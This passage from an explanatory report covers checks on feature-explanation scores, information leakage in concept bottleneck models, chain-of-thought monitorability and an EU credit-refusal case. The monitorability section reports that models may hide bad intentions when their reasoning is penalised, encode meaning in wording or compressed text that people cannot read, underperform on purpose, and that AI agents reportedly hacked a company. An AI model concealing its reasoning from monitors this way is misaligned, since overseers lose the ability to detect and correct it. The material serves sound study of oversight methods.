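Other choices do affect rankings. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the collection of texts and the examples drawn from it changed scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and also changed which features scored highest. If a researcher compares two autoencoders on different texts, the difference in scores may therefore come from the texts.

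The shortcut is a bigger problem when developers train a judge. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict from a feature's explanation which tokens activate it. The model scored 0.526 on features it had not seen, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the new texts, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193, which means that much of what it had learned applied only to the way Neuronpedia prepares its texts.

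### Three controls

Given these findings, researchers need controls to run alongside the ordinary score. Each control removes something the score is supposed to depend on. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend on what was removed.

| Control | What the tester does | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations | Gives each feature another feature's explanation | The score doesn't depend on the explanation |
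| Random network | Repeats the whole procedure on a model with random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | Answers the same items from positions, marks or the order of texts | The items give away the answers |

Some results pass the first control easily. When Chen shuffled the explanations, scores on the texts cut at random points fell from 0.331 to 0.013 for Jev and from 0.194 to 0.019 for Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues found that explanations paired with random neurons predicted practically nothing. So the explanations carry some information, even where their scores are too high.

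Shuffling can't replace the random network, because a random model's feature that is active on "lizard" would score well with the explanation "the word 'lizard'" and badly with "the word 'return'", just as a trained model's would. The random network can't replace the third control either. If the marks reveal the answers, trained and random models may both score well for that reason, and a tester could wrongly conclude that their features are equally simple.

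For the third control, the tester should choose the rules before seeing the results, since a search through enough rules will find one that works by luck. Chen also proposes removing the shortcuts from the items. Cutting texts at random points removed the position shortcut, and the best single position then scored only 0.015. For fuzzing, the tester could copy the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating text onto each non-activating one. Any rule based only on marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen proved this mathematically but did not build such a test.

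Suppose the explanations for a model's features have an average balanced accuracy of 0.85 in fuzzing, compared with 0.52 when the explanations are shuffled and 0.55 for the best rule that ignores them. An engineer can conclude that the explanations help to predict when the features are active. But if explanations for a random network's features also score 0.84, the engineer still doesn't know whether the model's features reflect anything it has learned. The engineer would next have to measure how many different words activate the features, or change the features and see what happens to the output.

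## Concept bottleneck models: detecting information that the stated concepts do not show

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the meanings of the network's units before training, whereas researchers usually look for these meanings afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides a network into a concept predictor and a label predictor. For a photograph of a bird, the concept predictor gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of 112 concepts, such as "black wings", and the label predictor predicts the species from these scores alone. For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts are ten clinical signs, including bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis.

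For this design to be interpretable, the label should depend only on what the concept names describe. A person who reads the concepts then knows everything the label predictor used. A radiologist can also correct the model. If it reports a bone spur that she recognises as a flaw in the image, she changes the score and the label predictor recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

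Leakage is information that passes through the concepts without being part of their stated meaning. It violates the requirement because it makes the explanation incomplete, even if every listed concept is correct.

### A hidden signal in a concept score

Suppose a model has to tell cardinals from summer tanagers, and its only concept is "red wings". Every bird in the test has red wings, so the true concept is "present" in all 200 photographs and can't help. The concept predictor gives these scores:

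| Score for "red wings" | Cardinals | Tanagers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 90 |

A reader would take both scores to mean "present". But if the label predictor learns to answer "cardinal" when the score is above 0.94 and "tanager" when it is below, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, while someone who knew only that the wings were red would be right half the time.

The leak also makes interventions unreliable. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at a tanager whose score for red wings is 0.91, agrees that its wings are red and sets the score to 1. The output changes to "cardinal", although she only confirmed the model's prediction that the wings were red.

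Whether the label predictor can learn such a signal depends partly on how the developers train it. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Independent training:** the label predictor learns from the true concepts, so it never sees a 0.91 during training.
- **Sequential training:** the developers train the concept predictor first, then train the label predictor on its scores.
- **Joint training:** both learn together, so the concept predictor gets some reward for scores that reveal the species.

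The joint model misidentified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 24.0 percent for the independent model and 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy to check whether the concepts kept their meaning, and the joint model got about 97 percent of them right. In the example with the red wings, concept accuracy is 100 percent, so this check wouldn't find the leak.

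### Accurate predictions from irrelevant concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but left out every image of a 4 or 5. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a label predictor that used their true values could only guess. A label predictor that used the model's scores for the two concepts was right 69 percent of the time.

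Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the model sequentially, so joint training wasn't the cause. Their explanation is that a score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "is a 4" and "is not a 4". For example, a 9 might score 0.03 and a 0 might score 0.001, which both mean "no" but still distinguish the two digits. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which the images varied most, and those positions were enough to tell odd from even with 86 percent accuracy.

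In another experiment, the label depended on three unrelated facts and was positive if at least two of them were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model concepts for only two of the facts. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The true values of two facts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when exactly one of them is true, the label depends on the third. The model reached 0.999. Its score for each of the two concepts also contained information about the missing fact.

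Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in knee X-rays. They trained models with one clinical concept at a time and measured the error in predicted severity. Predicting from a concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had only a predicted score for that concept, yet their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. Their error was nearly the same whichever concept they used. A score can legitimately be more precise than a radiologist's grade, but that wouldn't explain this similarity. Independently trained models did about as well as predictions from the true values.

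One remedy is to round the concept scores so that the label predictor receives only "present" or "absent". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Models with exact scores were still highly accurate, but rounding reduced accuracy to around 50 percent, as it should be when the concepts are uninformative.

But rounding doesn't always work. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species in Koh and colleagues' data its own code. Instead of rounding, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega penalize the model during training for anything a concept's representation contains beyond the concept itself (*There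 Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

### Measuring leakage in bits

A tester can measure leakage by comparing the scores with the true concepts, without asking anyone to read them. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) introduce a measure called concept-task leakage (CTL). *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which reuses it, gives this formula for a single concept:

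CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here *y* is the label, *c* is the true concept and *ĉ* is its score. H(*y*) is the entropy of the label, which is how uncertain the label is before the tester knows anything else. I(*ĉ*; *y*) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the score reduces this uncertainty. For the 200 photographs, the calculation works as follows:

1. Half the birds are cardinals and half are tanagers, so H(*y*) is 1 bit.
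2. The true concept is "present" for every bird. Knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so I(*c*; *y*) is 0.
3. Among the birds with a score of 0.97, 90 percent are cardinals. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. It is the same among those with a score of 0.91, so I(*ĉ*; *y*) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.
4. CTL is (0.53 − 0) / 1 = 0.53.

A model without leakage has a CTL of 0. Rounding all the scores to "present" would also reduce the CTL in this example to 0.

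Parisini and colleagues' other measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares pairs of concepts. It is above 0 if the scores for two concepts share more information than the true concepts do. For example, the score for "red wings" might rise whenever the beak is hooked, even if beak shape and wing colour are unrelated in the birds.

To validate the measures, Parisini and colleagues used models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts, and also compared leakage with how models respond to interventions. Correcting a score should help less if the score represents something other than the concept it is named after. The measures predicted how models behaved under interventions. A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss leakage, because two models can be equally accurate when only one leaks.

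Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. It is 0 if the scores add no information about the label. To estimate it, the tester trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores. The uncertainty of each is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. With the red-winged birds, the first classifier can only give each species a probability of 50 percent, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The second gives the correct species 90 percent in 180 cases and 10 percent in the other 20, for an average of 0.47 bits. The leakage is again 0.53 bits.

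With several concepts, the two approaches can give different results. Suppose a model also scores "red tail", which every bird has, and each of the two concepts scores 0.91 for half the birds and 0.97 for the other half. The two scores always match for cardinals and always differ for tanagers. With equal numbers of each species, one score alone gives no information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both 0. But the two scores together identify every bird's species, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit.

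They tested it on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, and others affected only the scores and the label. Across 30 levels of leakage, the estimate generally fell as they moved more features into the true concepts. The estimates depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This happens when the classifier with more information predicts worse. The experiment shows that the estimate usually moves in the right direction, but not that a value such as 0.53 is accurate on real data.

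Other tests look at which concepts support the decision. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes the most influential concepts, which should make accuracy fall quickly if there is no leakage. A slow fall could also come from overlapping concepts, since "dark wings" can partly replace "black wings". In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute. They used this measure to compare architectures and training methods, and reported that models using only relevant concepts could match the best image classifiers on common datasets. Their measure requires a way to decide which concepts are relevant.

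### When a low leakage score is misleading

A model can have almost no measured leakage because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated two leakage measures, CTL and ICL, for four architectures, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. ECBM had the lowest values of the four, a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of 0.000, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain why it chose a label, even though they contain almost no extra information.

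The tester therefore also needs to check whether the scores are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a visible score and an internal list of numbers. They could not reconstruct the predictions from the visible scores because the missing information was in the internal lists.

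Leakage measures also depend on what the tester treats as the true concepts. In CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, each image had annotations from one online worker. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with a majority vote for each species. If most crows had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings", even if its wings were hidden.

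With these labels, every photograph of a species has the same list of concepts, and no two species share a list. The true concepts therefore identify the species completely, so H(*y* | *c*) is 0. Makonnen and colleagues' measure must also be 0, however the model gets its scores. Rounding doesn't help either, because a correct list of yes-or-no concepts still identifies the species.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agreed with the original annotations in about 82 percent of cases. A model that judged each photograph by what was visible would therefore match the species labels about as often. Koh and colleagues' models matched them 97 percent of the time, which suggests that the models often inferred the concepts from the species, although some of the disagreement between the labels and the annotations comes from the online workers' mistakes.

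When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations, the best identified 37.5 percent of the birds, while widely used concept models exceed 70 percent. They don't treat 37.5 percent as a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits. But when they forced each concept score to depend on a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, so most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the image.

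Even these local scores didn't always depend on the right part of the bird. With species labels, the scores for wing and tail concepts often responded to the head. In concept embedding models, covering the part that a concept refers to barely changed its score. Margeloiu and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2021, because heat maps for "wing pattern" marked the whole bird. Covering the part gives better evidence than a heat map because it directly tests whether the score depends on that part.

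### What a reader of the concept names would miss

Suppose the bank uses a concept bottleneck model that reads account statements. Ana's letter lists three findings: heavy debts, a missed payment and a steady income. Their names are clear and all three are correct. But the score for "steady income" is 0.91 instead of 0.97 because her statements show purchases in a particular neighbourhood, and this difference leads to the refusal. Ana can't see this in the letter, and a loan officer who saw the score would still read it as "yes".

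Asking Ana whether she understands the letter wouldn't reveal the problem. Asking people to predict the model's decisions might show that something is wrong, because two applicants with the same list of concepts could get different results. To find the cause, the tester needs the exact scores, the true concepts and enough cases to see the pattern. A program can compare all of these, but a person who reads only the concept names doesn't see them.

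A concept's name can also look meaningful when it has no role in the prediction. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in a method called VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza". In the examples shown, the model still identified the species correctly from one or two of these concepts. The method assigns concepts to particular species before annotating the photographs, so a concept can reveal the species whatever its name is. With the original names, this shortcut would be hard to notice because a label such as "red wings" seems like a good reason for the prediction.

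High accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are named correctly either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studied models that add concepts to a network after training. Replacing the learned concepts with the same number of random mixtures of the network's activity reduced accuracy only slightly.

### When the list of concepts is too short

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. Developers rarely have a complete list of concepts. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either be inaccurate or need information from outside the list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information while each named concept stays in a separate part of the representation, where a person can correct it.

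One of Espinosa Zarlenga's models had 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed values that could carry any information. Its training included predicting the species with all 22 concepts set to their true values. It identified 73 percent of the birds, compared with 48 percent for an independently trained model with the same concepts, and it benefited more from interventions. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Of the five largest weights for each species, they shared 4.3 on average. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5.

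This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to spoil interventions, but it doesn't show that the label depends only on the named concepts. The accuracies imply that the leaky model was right about at least a quarter of the birds that the other model got wrong, probably because of the 500 unnamed values. Even when the largest weights are the same, many smaller ones can decide a close case. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that they are still useful and that avoiding leakage would reduce accuracy too much.

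The leaky model could be acceptable if the bank only needs loan officers to be able to correct wrong concepts, but not if a refused applicant must be able to learn every condition that led to the refusal.

A leakage score can't show whether the concept list is adequate. A loan model whose only concept is "has a bank account" could have no leakage and still be useless. A high score also doesn't identify the missing information, which might be a harmless concept such as "scales" or a troubling one such as an applicant's neighbourhood. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies an insufficient concept list as one cause of leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts revise the concepts when exact concept scores predict the label much better than rounded ones. A bank could add the neighbourhood as a concept, retrain the model and measure the leakage again. If the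 leakage fell, the neighbourhood would probably account for some of the hidden information, and the bank could decide whether its loans should depend on it.

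## The written reasoning of language models: checking that it stays readable and complete

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the bank has a language model assess loan applications. Before refusing Ana, it might write that her debts are 55 percent of her income, that the limit is 40 percent, and that two years in a job is too short for an exception. The model reads its own text as it continues, so the text can influence the decision as well as explain it.

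Developers want a model's written reasoning to stay understandable mainly so that they can monitor it. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to trick a user into giving the model control of a computer. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 if the system had been running. They add that such monitoring works only as long as the reasoning remains informative.

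### Legibility, coverage and faithfulness

At Google DeepMind, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score two properties of reasoning text from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well a person can follow the text. Coverage is how far it contains the steps that the person would need to reach the same answer. In their examples, a model has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and it correctly answers 5:

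| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and does all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Does the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Computes only √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like 3² + 4², then 9 + 16, then 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Consists of random letters | 0 | 0 |

The German text scores 0 for legibility because the question was in English. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person who asked the question will be the first to check the reasoning, and they think a monitor should notice an unexpected change of language anyway.

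Neither scale measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. A model might have memorised that this triangle's longest side is 5 and still write out the theorem, and its text would score 4 on both scales. Emmons and colleagues leave faithfulness aside because nobody can fully read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Instead, they argue that if a model can't solve a problem without writing, some of the necessary work must be in the writing, so they rate only hard problems. They also leave out wrong answers, because a model may write confused text simply because the problem is too hard for it.

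Davies and Bearman describe three ways for reasoning to be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. A tester can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions the hint.
- The model needs to write something, but the words don't express the computation that it performs while writing them. A tester can alter or delete parts of the text and check whether the answers get worse as expected.
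- The choice of words contains a hidden code. A tester can reword the text without changing its meaning, and a drop in performance would show that the exact wording mattered.

Readers can't replace these tests. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on the questions where people largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42 percent of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the steps that mattered most could be recovered fairly easily from the text when the model's answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. Emmons and colleagues rate only correct answers, so a high score in their system is little help in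 identifying which of the readable steps the answer depended on.

### An automatic rating

Emmons and colleagues produce the ratings with a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They give it a long prompt that contains the purpose of the test, both scales and the triangle examples, followed by the problem and the reasoning to be rated. They instruct the judge in the prompt to imagine a typical person without outside help.

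They rated five models on four sets of hard problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, then repeated the ratings with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (Pro as judge) | Legibility (Flash as judge) | Coverage (Pro as judge) | Coverage (Flash as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
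| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, no text scored below 2 for legibility. The problems it identified were mostly circular or convoluted reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. Coverage scores were slightly lower. For example, Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess a crucial step without marking it as a guess, or presented a result as remembered from a textbook.

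Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences between models negligible, and the second judge's scores support this. Changing the judge lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.6 points that separate the best and worst models under the first judge. Both judges ranked the five models in the same order for legibility. But both judges are Gemini models and ranked the two Gemini models first, so the comparison doesn't rule out that they favour the way Gemini models write.

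The researchers checked the ratings in two ways. First, they took a model's solution to a chemistry problem, which a person had judged perfect, and damaged it by hand, either making the wording more and more flowery until it was nonsense or removing more and more of the steps. The judge's scores matched the ones they had intended, but this was partly because they had used these same cases to improve the prompt.

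In the second check, Emmons and colleagues automatically damaged many more texts. To reduce legibility, they encoded the text, translated it into an invented language or replaced words with senseless ones, which lowered legibility scores from nearly 100 percent to between 0 and 50 percent. Removing important steps or random paragraphs lowered coverage, often without affecting the legibility of what remained. The judge therefore detects severe damage of known kinds. Emmons and colleagues report no wider study of whether people give the same scores, and they acknowledge that models could become hard to follow in ways the tests didn't simulate.

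### When training changes the language

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how reasoning becomes harder to follow. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions. Others were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, so nothing directly encouraged these copies to write readable reasoning.

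Sullivan and Koller measured legibility by how early another reader could guess the answer:

1. A trained model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90 percent of the way through.
3. Three other small language models see each partial text, without the question, and guess the answer.
4. A guess counts as correct if it matches the trained model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

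The area between the curves for reinforcement learning and imitation summarises the results. A negative area means that reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than imitation did. The areas were −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. Comparing copies with similar accuracy gave almost the same result.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. Before training, about 61 percent of Qwen's responses had the correct answer in first or last place, and its accuracy rose to 79 percent largely because it learned to stop after answering. Llama started at about 8 percent and reached 23 percent, so it needed new skills, and its language changed as it learned them. This is a reasonable explanation, but three models and one set of problems are too few to rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

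A weakness of the measure is that it would rate a text as highly legible for stating the answer in its first sentence, even if the rest were gibberish, and would rate a clear argument poorly if it reached its result only at the end. The readers were also small models, not people, and may have struggled with the arithmetic. The result therefore supports the claim that the two kinds of training produce different text more strongly than the claim that people would find one harder to read.

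Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift during this kind of training limits the reward a model can achieve. They define drift as a distance from human writing:

drift = average over problems of Σ *P* ln(*P*/π)

*P* is the probability that a person would produce a particular combination of reasoning and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum runs over all combinations. Because the definition includes the answer, a model can drift without its reasoning becoming harder to read. Suppose people get a problem right 80 percent of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but is right 99 percent of the time. Its drift is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the drift is about 0.88, and it grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

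Sullivan and Koller reply that if reasoning that used to mislead people now leads to correct answers, its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow but rarely think of. So the theorem doesn't show that better models must become unreadable.

### What a monitor can infer

OpenAI measures monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use what it sees to work out a particular fact about a model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the text must contain the information and the monitor must understand it. Monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

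OpenAI tests a monitor in three ways. In intervention tests, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, such as mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Unlike ratings of legibility, all three kinds of test have a known correct answer.

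The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form a product of two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80 percent of the real cases and clears 90 percent of the other cases scores 0.72. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0 because it clears none of the other cases.

Intervention tests are harder to score because a model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it chooses answer C in 30 percent of attempts without a hint and in 70 percent with one. The hint accounts for 40 of the 70 percentage points, so about 57 percent of the C answers given with the hint are due to it. The researchers estimate these rates from 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without. If a hint has no effect, it will still look effective about half the time by chance. The monitor will then seem to have missed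 an influence when there was none to detect.

This produced a false alarm at OpenAI during one training run, when monitorability on a test of deliberately poor performance seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming, and that the score now depended on noise. They now use 60 percent of the attempts to decide whether an intervention has a clear effect, and calculate the score from the rest. Under this rule, too few problems qualified late in the run for them to report a score.

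Other developers can use most of these tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied them to DiffusionGemma, which generates text by a different method from most language models. It found that DiffusionGemma's monitorability was similar to Gemma's, although DiffusionGemma wrote less. On the one outcome-property test available, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect.

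### Changes between model generations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model at the time, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the difference in ordinary conditions came from Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning, and more often writing little or none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote as much as Sol, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did.

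A legibility score alone could miss this change, because short text can be clear. A coverage score should fall when steps are missing, provided the judge doesn't fill them in from its own knowledge.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared, and it may be better at following its own style of reasoning than Astra's. This wouldn't explain reasoning that is missing altogether, which OpenAI gives as the main cause. When OpenAI's researchers read some of the surprising cases, they also found several where the monitor or the test was at fault. In one test where Astra appeared to do slightly better, most of the monitor's misses came from disagreements with the grader about what had happened.

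Other developers have also reported difficulties. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although the company still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. They report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The companies use different tests and definitions, so these statements don't show which company's models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers disclose five indicators, including legibility and faithfulness, and let qualified outsiders see the raw reasoning. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discloses all five, but each indicator has been disclosed by at least one of them.

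Newer models may also be able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can do without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". This weakens the argument from difficulty, because a problem that a model could solve only with written reasoning in 2025 may not require it of a successor. The successor's text could then get full marks for legibility and coverage even if it didn't contribute to the answer. A tester would first have to check that the model fails the problem when it can't write.

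Media reports suggested that Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the reports. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

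### Rewarding readable reasoning

Emmons and colleagues advise against training a model on their scores, though a developer who sees legibility fall might want to reward readable text. Their legibility scale gives the top score to any text a person can follow, even if the text reveals nothing about the answer.

Coverage doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose the bank's language model refuses Ana partly because of her neighbourhood, and writes this in abbreviations that the judge marks as hard to follow. Training could raise the model's legibility score by teaching it either to spell the reason out or to leave it out. If the model leaves it out, the remaining text still mentions her debts and her short time in the job, which would be enough to justify the refusal. The judge would find every step needed to reach the decision and could give full marks for coverage too, even though the bank could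 no longer see that her neighbourhood played a part.

Evidence that training for readable reasoning can make it less informative comes mainly from a related kind of training, which penalises particular content in the reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, such penalties create pressure on a model to hide bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning text for the sake of monitoring. But a penalty for admitting misbehaviour encourages concealment more directly than a reward for plain language does. Sullivan and Koller report that training DeepSeek-R1 for consistent language made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance. This drop in performance doesn't show that the clearer text was less informative.

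Some researchers argue that the right training can make written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards reasoning that carries more information about the model's output. It estimates this information as mutual information, which was also used to measure leakage in concept bottleneck models. It found that the training restored useful signals in models whose reasoning was compressed or had become evasive, and the method needs no examples labelled as misbehaviour. The experiments used models deliberately built to have these problems, so the method may not work on problems that arise naturally in stronger systems. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) develops three further training methods meant to make the influence of interventions easier to detect.

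Rewarding a model's reasoning for the information it contains is safer than rewarding it for looking readable, but people may still be unable to use that information. If the bank's model wrote "blue" before every approval and "green" before every refusal, the word would perfectly predict the decision without explaining it to Ana.

### Text that a judge can follow and people cannot

A judge model might highly rate reasoning that people can't read, causing the bank to miss a violation. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted language models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use with little loss. Davies and Bearman mention a recent report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

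The tests on damaged text are somewhat reassuring. Gemini can probably decode simple ciphers and can certainly read German, yet it gave encoded text low legibility scores, and its prompt included an instruction to give German text 0. A judge can therefore follow an instruction to mark down text that it understands but the intended reader wouldn't. This is much harder with abbreviations and familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, because the judge has to estimate where a person would get lost. Emmons and colleagues note that the judge's abilities also affect coverage, since they determine which steps seem too obvious to write down.

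One possible precaution is to use a weaker judge. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies how well less capable models can follow the reasoning of more capable ones. But a weak model can fail to follow reasoning that a person would understand, and it may still understand shorthand that people don't. Models also don't necessarily understand one another. When Sullivan and Koller had copies of Llama or Gemma read each other's reasoning, copies trained separately by reinforcement learning understood one another less well than those trained by imitation, though Qwen showed the opposite pattern.

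Davies and Bearman recommend calibrating the judge against human ratings. The bank would do this by giving loan officers some of the texts that the judge rated 4 and asking them to state the reasons for each decision. If they couldn't, the judge's score would be wrong for that group of readers, even if another AI model could still use the text to catch misbehaviour.

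## Credit decisions: when a court or regulator finds an explanation inadequate

When a company refuses someone credit, the law may require it to explain why, and a court or regulator can rule that its explanation wasn't good enough. Such a ruling amounts to finding an interpretability violation, because the explanation did not meet a stated requirement.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

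An Austrian woman, known in the court papers as CK, wanted to take out or extend a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When the GDPR allows a company to make an important decision about someone entirely by machine, that person can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit agency owed CK this information even though the phone operator had turned her down. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data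 subjects* explains that this was because the CJEU had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

The dispute went through several stages in Austria:

1. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.
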